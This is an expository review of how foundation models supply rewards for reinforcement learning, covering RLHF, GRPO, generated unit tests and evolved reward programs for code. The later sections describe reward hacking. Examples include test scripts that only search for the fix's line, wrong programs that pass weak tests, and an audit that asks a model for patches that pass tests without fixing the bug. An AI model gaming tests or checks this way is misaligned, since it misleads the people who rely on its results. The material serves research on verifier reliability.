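# Foundation Models as Reward Sources: Generated Tests, Evolved Reward Functions and Model-Estimated Rewards

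## Rewards, proxies and what a foundation model can supply

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, robot controllers and chat assistants. Games have a built-in score that can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks don't, so somebody has to construct a reward for them. The usual methods were to have an engineer write a formula or to pay people to compare outputs. A foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data (text, code, images or video) and usable for many tasks, can instead write tests for an answer, write the reward formula as code, or judge the behaviour directly.

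### The loop and the return

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard loop. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

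J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

A sparse reward arrives only when the agent finishes the task. Its meaning is clear, but an untrained agent may never earn it, and if every attempt scores zero, the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, for example by rewarding a robot hand slightly for each centimetre it moves towards a cup. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. Engineers typically write the result as a weighted sum of terms for things like progress, energy use and collisions, and they have to get every sign and weight right. *Foundation-Model-Assisted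 Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, points out that each added term is also another way for the reward to diverge from the intended task. One family of shaping terms, built from differences in a "potential" that the designer assigns to each state, provably leaves the best policy unchanged under suitable conditions, but the proof doesn't show how to choose the potential.

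The same choice arises in training language models, where an outcome reward scores only the final answer and a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that outcome rewards are easier to build but can credit a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Process rewards catch more of this faulty reasoning, but they require labels for every step and a definition of a good step.

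The true reward is what the designer wants, but it is usually impossible to compute directly. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, a computable signal that stands in for the true reward. Because the algorithm receives only the proxy, a policy can gain reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a reward. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Most later work on language models follows the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

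They began with ordinary supervised training. Labellers wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of that length contains between 6 and 36 pairs. The team then fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula ties that number to the choices people made:

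P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 1 point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

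In the last stage the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends, so the long sum in J shrinks to a single term. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. The quantity it maximised was the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and π_ref a frozen reference model from the supervised stage. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It is zero when the models behave identically and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference lowers the reward by 2.3β. The reward model was trained on answers much like the reference model's, so its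 scores are less trustworthy for very different answers. Without some such constraint, training can go past the point where more proxy reward lowers the true reward, which is called overoptimisation.

The procedure worked well enough that later work in the field followed it. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

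### What human labels cost

A reward model saves human effort because, once trained on a set of comparisons, it can score any number of later answers. People are still needed, because as training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones labellers compared. To correct for this, Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training the reward model again.

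Human labelling is slow. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of open reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced some 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the annotation took about nine months. A training run produces answers much faster. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass over the questions yields about 9.2 million answers. At 3,000 labels a week, labelling each answer once would take nearly 60 years.

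Estimates of the cost of preference data vary considerably. The Skywork annotators' work cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a human label for a pair of summaries at $0.67 and a GPT-4 label at $0.06. Those are 2023 prices and exclude the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used $1.30 for a human preference sample, derived from crowdworker costs published in 2022, and $0.01 to $0.02 for a sample that open models both generated and labelled.

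They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and synthetic data at matched budgets. They used direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the experiment tests the labels more than reinforcement learning. On helpfulness, $1,000 of human data (769 examples) barely improved the models, while synthetic data delivered most of its gain within the first few hundred dollars. Synthetic data then stopped helping. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models surpassed their best synthetic-data result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

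One reservation is that a language model also graded the results, and it may favour the same kinds of output as the model that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked the grader against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, though the sample was small.

Human labels are a proxy too. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations record no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. People also tend to favour long answers, and fluent ones even when they are wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. So a foundation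 model that agrees with labellers as often as they agree with each other has matched a noisy standard, and may have learned the same biases.

### GRPO and the advantage

PPO needs a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than that. This network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer competes with the others in its group:

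advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps a KL penalty but adds it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Take a group of eight answers in which one is right (reward 1) and seven are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The right answer gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5, and each wrong one gets about −0.35. With seven right and one wrong the picture reverses: each right answer gets only about 0.35, and the single failure gets about −2.5. A rare success thus counts roughly seven times as much as a routine one. (Some implementations divide by 8 instead of 7 when they compute the standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and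 0.38.)

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from the recorded solve rates of about 215,000 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples more.

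Researchers disagree about the division. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops it because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Bay and Yearick show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a question the policy solves once in eight tries gets about 66% of the weight of one it solves half the time under GRPO, and about 44% under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight can be a bias or a benefit, depending on the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that removing the division also gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

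The formula works with rewards from any verifier, meaning anything whose verdict is used as reward, but it amplifies some of the verifier's mistakes. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of 2.5, the same as a correct answer would get if the other seven were wrong. This does the most harm on hard problems, where correct answers are too rare to outweigh the wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

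### A test, a reward program or a judgement

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports growing evidence that foundation models can replace people as a source of feedback. The kind of feedback a model supplies varies from case to case, and this difference has many consequences.

A test checks one piece of work against an expected result. For a programming problem, the model writes inputs and the outputs that a correct program should return. A computer runs the candidate program on the inputs, and the reward depends on how many tests the program passes.

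A reward program is code that computes a reward from the state of an environment, such as the position of a robot's fingers or the speed of a ball. A foundation model writes the program from a description of the task. In systems such as Eureka, the model also revises the program based on how policies trained with it performed.

A judgement is the model's own assessment of behaviour. A foundation model prompted or trained as a judge reads an answer or looks at an image and returns a score, a preference between two candidates, or a pass-or-fail verdict.

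| What the model supplies | When the model runs | Can people read and check the reward? | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Before training, for each problem; after that a computer only executes the tests | Yes, one test at a time; gaps between the tests are harder to see | A task description, and often a reference answer to check the tests against |
| Reward program | Before training, and again between training runs if the model revises the code | Yes, as code; its effect on behaviour shows only after training | A task description, access to the environment's variables, and a fitness function to rank candidate programs |
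| Judgement | During training, for each answer or state, or beforehand to label data for a smaller reward model | Only in part: people can read the instructions and any stated reasons, but the rule itself lies in the network's weights | Principles or a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria), and sometimes reference answers |

When the foundation model is used affects how often it has to run. In a run the size of DeepSeekMath's, a model that writes one set of tests per question would do so 144,000 times, while a judge that reads every answer would run 9.2 million times. An alternative to judging every answer is to collect judgements in advance and train a small reward model on them, as RLHF does with human comparisons. The small model takes little compute to run, but the judgements it learned from become outdated as the policy changes.

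Readable code is easier to audit than a judge's verdict, but its errors can still be hard to spot. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an instruction to keep an object stable. A person understands this, but a program has to measure something specific, which could be the object's rotation, the contact force, the object's motion in the camera image or some mixture. A program that mistakes the direction of an axis will run without an error message and reward the wrong movement every time. Judges are more useful where no such measurement exists. In early work of this kind, users described the fairness or negotiating style they wanted in plain language, and a GPT-family model scored the agent's behaviour against that description. The behaviour first had to be put into words the model could interpret, and anything left out of that text could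 not affect the score.

The fitness function in the table is the task measure used to rank candidate reward programs during a search, such as the share of attempts in which the robot succeeds. People have to supply this measure, so this form of automated reward design requires a task whose success they can already measure. The search adds a denser signal that a policy can learn from. If a task has no such measure, the ranking has to rely on the judgement of people or another model, and both make errors.

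## Generated test cases as a reward for code

A test pairs an input with an expected output. For a function `square(n)` that should return n², one test is the input 3 with the expected output 9. The same test can score any number of programs.

Some tests expose more mistakes than others. Suppose the task is to square a number, and a faulty program doubles it instead. A test with input 2 and expected output 4 misses the mistake, because doubling 2 also gives 4. A test with input 3 and expected output 9 catches it. A test can also be wrong. If a model writes 6 as the expected output for 3, the test rejects every correct program (a false negative) and accepts the doubling program (a false positive).

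A language model can generate hundreds of test inputs, but the expected outputs are harder to get because producing them requires knowing what the function should do with each input. These outputs can come from the model's own prediction, a trusted solution, agreement among many sampled programs and tests, or tests that programmers have already written.

### Predicting the output or computing it

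The simplest approach is to ask the model for both the test input and the expected output. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave several models a programming problem and a faulty program, and asked for a test that would expose the fault. GPT-4-turbo predicted the right output 41% of the time, GPT-4o 34% and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 27%. Newer models would probably do better, but accuracy also depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote correct tests 73% of the time for short Python exercises but only 21% of the time for problems from the contest site Codeforces.

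Li and colleagues argue that predicting a test's output takes about as much reasoning as writing the program. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a useful test often needs no general algorithm, since the answer to one small case can be worked out directly. However, the unusual inputs that expose faulty programs also tend to be the ones whose outputs are hardest to predict, as an experiment in *ATGEN* illustrates. When training rewarded the model for inputs that could expose a fault, 63% of its inputs could do so, but it predicted only 45% of the outputs correctly. When training rewarded only tests that were both correct and fault-exposing, output accuracy rose to 68% and the share of fault-exposing inputs fell to 48%. Under both rewards, about 30% of the tests were both correct and fault-exposing.

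A model can also write a program for the problem and run it to get a test's expected output. Because that program may be wrong, *DuET* (2026) also has the model trace pseudocode step by step, then chooses the output by a weighted vote over the results of both methods.

If a trusted solution exists, running it on any input gives the expected output for a test. RobustTests, the method in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gets its outputs this way. But even a correct solution gives a meaningless answer when the input breaks the problem's rules. For example, a contest problem may specify that the input describes a tree, and two correct programs can return different results when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write a small program for each problem, called a validator, to check inputs against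 the stated rules. The validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid.

The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) identifies two further assumptions behind this method. The solution must satisfy the requirement, and the test must ignore incidental behaviour, such as the order in which a program lists equally good answers. The larger restriction is that the method only works on problems that somebody has already solved.

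### Agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, found a way to use unreliable tests without any trusted solution. A model writes many programs for a problem and, separately, many tests. The computer runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group then gets a score:

score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

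CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with three programs and five tests for the squaring function. The table below fills in their pattern with concrete cases.

| Test | Program A: n × n | Program B: n² | Program C: n + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 9 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0 → 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 → 4 | pass | pass | pass |
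| 3 → 6 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass |
| 1 → 2 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass |

Programs A and B pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Program C, which is faulty, passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. Ranking the programs only by the number of tests passed would have put C first.

The same thing happened on a real problem, which was to check whether all the numbers in a list lie below a threshold. One group of 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold, yet passed 226 of the generated tests. The correct group passed only 218 but contained 61 programs, so its score, the number of programs multiplied by the number of tests passed, was 13,298 against 6,780.

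On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, a single program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was correct 47.0% of the time. Using CodeT to choose among 100 programs, with up to 500 generated tests per problem, raised this to 65.8%. With only ten tests, one from each of ten samples, accuracy was 56.5%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that wrong programs fail in different ways and so rarely agree. This assumption breaks down when the model misreads the problem, because its programs and tests then contain the same error. On 53 of the 164 problems, a weaker model, code-cushman-001, generated a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. Chen and colleagues traced about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the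 task.

CodeT chooses among finished programs and doesn't train anything. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement to discard invalid tests when no reference solution exists. Using agreement as a training reward looks riskier, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which would weaken the assumption that wrong programs rarely agree. Running every program on every test also takes time. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which uses CodeT as a baseline, cut the number of test-writing samples from 100 to 20 on a benchmark with longer problems because generating the tests took too much compute.

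### Packaging the tests that programmers wrote

Programmers who fix a bug often add a test that would have caught it. On GitHub, the fix and the test usually arrive together in a pull request (a proposed change to a project), and many pull requests link to a written report of the problem. The report can serve as the task and the test as the reward, but somebody has to install the right software and get the test running. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to do this setup.

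A model first splits each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch. The agent applies the test patch to the old, faulty version of the project, installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that reports a pass or a fail. The script usually runs the programmers' own tests, but if there is no simple way to run them, the agent may write a new one. The pipeline then runs the script twice, and it must fail before the fix and pass after it. If the bug were the doubling program, a script that tried only the input 2 would pass both times, so the pipeline would reject it. The agent sees the result and can revise its script over up to 100 turns. On a set of held-out pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. *MEnvAgent* (2026) applies the same fail-then-pass check in another pipeline.

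A script can satisfy the check without running any of the project's code, for example by searching the source file for the line that the fix added. Such a script would reject a different but correct fix and accept a broken program that contained the line. Chen and colleagues have a language model inspect each script for such shortcuts while the agent is still working, and count a flagged script as a failure. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection.

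The team started from 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks from almost 53,000 projects, in Python, JavaScript, Go, Java, Rust and other languages. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using the pass-or-fail result as the reward, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%. Without a matching run on other tasks, we can't attribute the gain to these tests in particular, but it suggests that the signal is good enough to learn from.

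A test script can pass the double run, which checks that it separates one faulty version of the code from one fixed version, without matching the written bug report. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a filter that the Qwen team later added for tasks in which the test and the report disagree.

### All-or-nothing reward and reward by pass rate

The test results have to be combined into a single number. CodeRL (2022) was an early system that used unit-test results as a reward for a language model, and Li and colleagues count it among the work that showed this was viable. Systems of that period relied on algorithms such as PPO, but GRPO has been the usual choice since DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which learned from curated public problems. Many groups now also generate tests to extend or replace the curated ones.

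All-or-nothing reward gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, while pass-rate reward gives it the fraction of tests it passes. The doubling program passes two of the three correct tests in the table above, so it would earn 0.67 under pass-rate reward and 0 under all-or-nothing reward. The main argument for all-or-nothing reward is that a program that handles only the easy cases is usually of little use.

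Under the stricter rule, every program in a GRPO group may fail at least one test on a hard problem, and the group then contributes nothing to training. Every correct program can also go without a reward because of a single wrong test. Suppose that 10% of tests are wrong, about the share that Zhang and colleagues found after validation, and that a problem has 40 of them. If errors were independent, only 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, of problems would have a fully correct set. Training on such tests still worked, so the errors probably cluster in certain problems, or many invalid tests are harmless.

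Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which a program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of its pass rate in between. Passing 39 of 40 tests earns just under 0.1, and passing the last one adds about a full point. They trained Qwen3-32B on the RobustTests data with this reward and with all-or-nothing reward, then compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The compromise scored 68.4% and all-or-nothing reward scored 67.8%. When they removed the validators, so that more wrong tests got through, the gap widened, with scores of 67.2% and 66.0%. These results fit the argument about wrong tests, but differences of about a point could partly be chance.

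Changing the one-tenth factor to anything between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference. One possible explanation is that in a group where every program is partly correct, the factor cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The same division magnifies tiny differences. If seven programs pass 20 of 40 tests and the eighth passes 21, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it were the only correct program in the group. Pass-rate reward therefore lets the policy learn from hard problems, but it may learn only how to pass one extra test.

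### Training a model to write better tests

The quality of the tests matters separately from the quality of the programs. In the CodeT experiments, the model InCoder solved 34.4% of a set of basic Python problems when CodeT used InCoder's own tests to select among its programs. With tests from the stronger code-davinci-002, the figure rose to 50.3%.

Even tests from a model without special training can support reinforcement learning. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used existing code data to build a large set of questions with generated tests. They ran sampled programs on the tests, turned differences in pass rate into preference pairs, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. Choosing the best of 32 programs with this reward model improved Llama-3.1-8B by 10 points on average and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 5. They also used the question set for reinforcement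 learning, applied directly to the base version of the Qwen model. After 80 training steps, its result improved by over 25% on HumanEval-plus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and by 6% on a second benchmark. A base model has had no training in following instructions, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

Wang and colleagues went further and trained the test writer too. Their method, CURE, uses reinforcement learning to teach one model both to write programs and to test them, and the resulting models carry the name ReasonFlux-Coder. For each problem the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Existing ground-truth tests determine which programs are correct and also supply the reward for programs. The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats them:

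- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

With programs A, B and C from the earlier table, the test 3 → 9 earns 1. The test 2 → 4 earns 0 because it is correct but no incorrect program fails it, and the wrong test 3 → 6 earns −1. A nonsensical test such as 3 → 7, which every program fails, also earns 0. Rewarding every test that all correct programs pass would give 3 → 9 and 2 → 4 the same reward, which would encourage trivial tests.

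The rule comes from an analysis of when counting passed tests ranks a correct program above a wrong one. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Wang and colleagues assume that correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all wrong ones. With enough tests the ranking then becomes reliable if, and only if, this quantity is positive:

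μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

Suppose only 30% of the tests are correct, a is 0.4 and b is 0.15. Then μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.075. With enough tests, the ranking still works even though most of them are wrong, because wrong programs seldom match a wrong answer. When the only possible answers are yes and no, they match far more often, and μ can turn negative. The analysis also bounds the chance of a wrong ranking with m tests at roughly e^(−μ²m/8). Raising the share of correct tests to 80% increases μ to 0.45, six times as high, so the same bound needs 1/36 as many tests.

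Training on 4,500 contest problems improved test writing far more than programming. The table shows percentage results on LiveBench, one of five benchmarks.

| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Correct programs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27.8 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-14B | 73.3 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 84.6 | 74.6 | 82.0 |

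The team then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, using ReasonFlux-Coder-4B only to write the tests that supplied the reward. A second run used ground-truth tests instead. The two runs produced comparable gains in programming, test writing and choosing the best of 16 programs.

This is the most direct evidence that generated tests can replace labelled ones, but it doesn't show that a weak model can supervise a strong one. The 4-billion-parameter model is smaller than the model it was used to train, but it reasons at length before answering and is by far the better programmer, as the table shows. It had also learned to write tests with the help of ground-truth tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that CURE does without reference programs but still relies on reference supervision.

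Li and colleagues' ATGen trains a model to write tests against an opponent. The test writer sees a problem and a faulty program, and earns reward for predicting the right output, exposing the fault and following the answer format. Once it can expose the fault, the opponent, another model, samples new programs for the same problem until one passes the writer's test but fails the human-written tests. That program becomes the next training example, so the faults get harder to find as the writer improves.

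The 7-billion-parameter version predicted 74% of outputs correctly and exposed the fault with a correct test 37% of the time. GPT-4-turbo did so 23% of the time, and UTGen, an earlier test writer trained by imitation, 16%. Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, since the same model trained without the opponent reached 34%. Asking the opponent to plant subtle bugs worked less well than collecting its natural mistakes, probably because planted bugs don't resemble the mistakes models actually make.

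Li and colleagues also used ATGen's tests as the reward for training a 3-billion-parameter code-writing model. It finished ahead of models trained on tests from UTGen or from plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the run with plain Qwen tests, the reward soon levelled off at about 0.7. The reward averaged three parts, two of which measured only formatting and had already reached 1, so the third, the pass rate, must have stayed near 0.1. The comparison has no run with human-written tests, so unlike the CURE experiment, it doesn't show how close any of the three sources comes to labelled data.

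RobustTests also builds its tests around faulty programs, but does so before training begins. A model writes programs for each problem, and Zhang and colleagues keep those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, since these are nearly right. They show the model batches of these programs and ask for inputs that would make at least one fail. After the validator checks the inputs and the trusted solution produces the expected outputs, they cluster the tests by which faulty programs each one catches. They draw the final set from every cluster to avoid filling it with tests that catch the same mistake.

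Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning on about 3,300 problems using RobustTests, compared with 65.3% to 66.2% using four other ways of generating tests. Part of that lead came from the reward rule, because the other four runs used all-or-nothing reward. When RobustTests also used all-or-nothing reward, it scored 67.8%, 1.6 points above the best alternative. Leaving out either the new tests or the clustering lowered the score by about a point.

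All of these methods have to run many tests against many programs. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict from the code alone whether a new test will run, whether it will reach lines that the existing tests miss, and whether it will catch deliberately inserted bugs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.69 out of 1 across the three predictions. Such a model is faster than running the tests, but its predictions can be wrong.

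Research on test writers continued through the autumn of 2026. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) examines the difference between correct tests and useful ones. *ExecCritic* (2026) is about coding agents that learn to test their own work, and *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) is about assigning credit to individual steps in writing a test.

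## Passing the tests without solving the task

When a wrong program passes all its tests and earns the reward, training reinforces the mistake. A policy can also pass by interfering with the tests or by looking up the answer, and better tests do little to prevent that.

### How often a pass means a correct answer

Two rates describe the mistakes of a test suite. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false negative rate, n, is the share of correct answers that fail. For training, the more useful number is the share of passing answers that are correct, which also depends on the policy's solve rate, s:

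share of passes that are correct = s(1 − n) / ( s(1 − n) + (1 − s)f )

Suppose that 5% of wrong answers pass the tests and 10% of correct answers fail. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a policy that solves 20% of its tasks and 1,000 from a policy that solves 2%.

| | Policy solves 20% | Policy solves 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 20 |
| Correct answers that pass | 180 | 18 |
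| Wrong answers | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40 | 49 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 82% | 27% |

The tests have the same error rates in both columns, but the weaker policy writes so many wrong answers that the small fraction that pass outnumber the correct answers that pass. At these error rates, this happens whenever the solve rate is below about 5.3%. Removing all false negatives would raise the share of the weaker policy's passing answers that are correct only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

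Suppose the errors are independent and the policy, trained with GRPO, solves 2% of tasks and writes eight answers to each. About 29% of groups then contain eight wrong answers, at least one of which passes, while 13.5% contain a correct answer that passes. The policy therefore learns only from wrong answers in about twice as many groups as it can learn from a correct one.

Training can still work under these conditions if the errors are random. A correct answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so on average a given correct answer earns far more reward than a given wrong one. The gap between these pass rates, here 0.85, is called Youden's J. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, with new flips on each pass through the data. They found that up to 15% noise did little damage.

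### Errors that repeat

Real test suites don't make random errors. As Zhang points out, a suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time.

In the squaring example, suppose the only test is 2 → 4. The policy writes a correct program in 2% of its attempts, the doubling program in 5%, and programs that fail the test in the rest. The false positive rate is about 5%, as in the table above, but the false positives are now all the same program. It receives full reward every time and appears 2.5 times as often as the correct one. More attempts won't average out this error, and the policy may converge on doubling.

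*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built chosen error patterns into the verifier for a simple task. Some patterns only slowed learning, while others stalled it or made performance collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J predicted the outcome well.

This also limits a mathematical correction for verifier errors. If the errors are random, the training algorithm can correct its updates using the false positive and false negative rates, and one version needs only the false negative rate. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that correcting for repeated errors requires knowing which answers the verifier gets wrong. Some of these errors can be found without a human judge by rewriting a correct mathematical answer. The verifier makes a false negative error if it rejects a version with the same meaning, and a false positive error if it accepts a version whose meaning has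 changed.

### Faults in curated test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, selected from 1,699 candidates after three experts reviewed each one. An agent receives a bug report and the old code, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that passes tests it can't see. Programmers wrote these tests when they fixed the original bugs. The audits below cover these tests rather than generated ones, so they don't give an error rate for the methods in the previous section. They do show how many faults can survive careful curation. SWE-Universe relies on similar tests, but has too many for such a review.

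OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, because they required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
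- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for extra functionality. One original pull request fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the 362 problems outside the audit may contain more. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, most of the faults it found were likely to be false negatives.

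Overly strict tests can also reward memorised details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A policy that didn't remember the parameter could write a sound fix and still fail the tests.

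OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, which describes one person's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable.

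The faults in SWE-bench Pro included overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions, misleading descriptions and tests with low coverage. Only low coverage lets incomplete fixes pass. The agent review counted it as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between them on any category. Missing checks appear harder to notice than unreasonable ones because they don't cause test failures that would draw attention to them.

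### Wrong patches that earned a reward

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for false positives by asking a model to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A program then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and compared the results.

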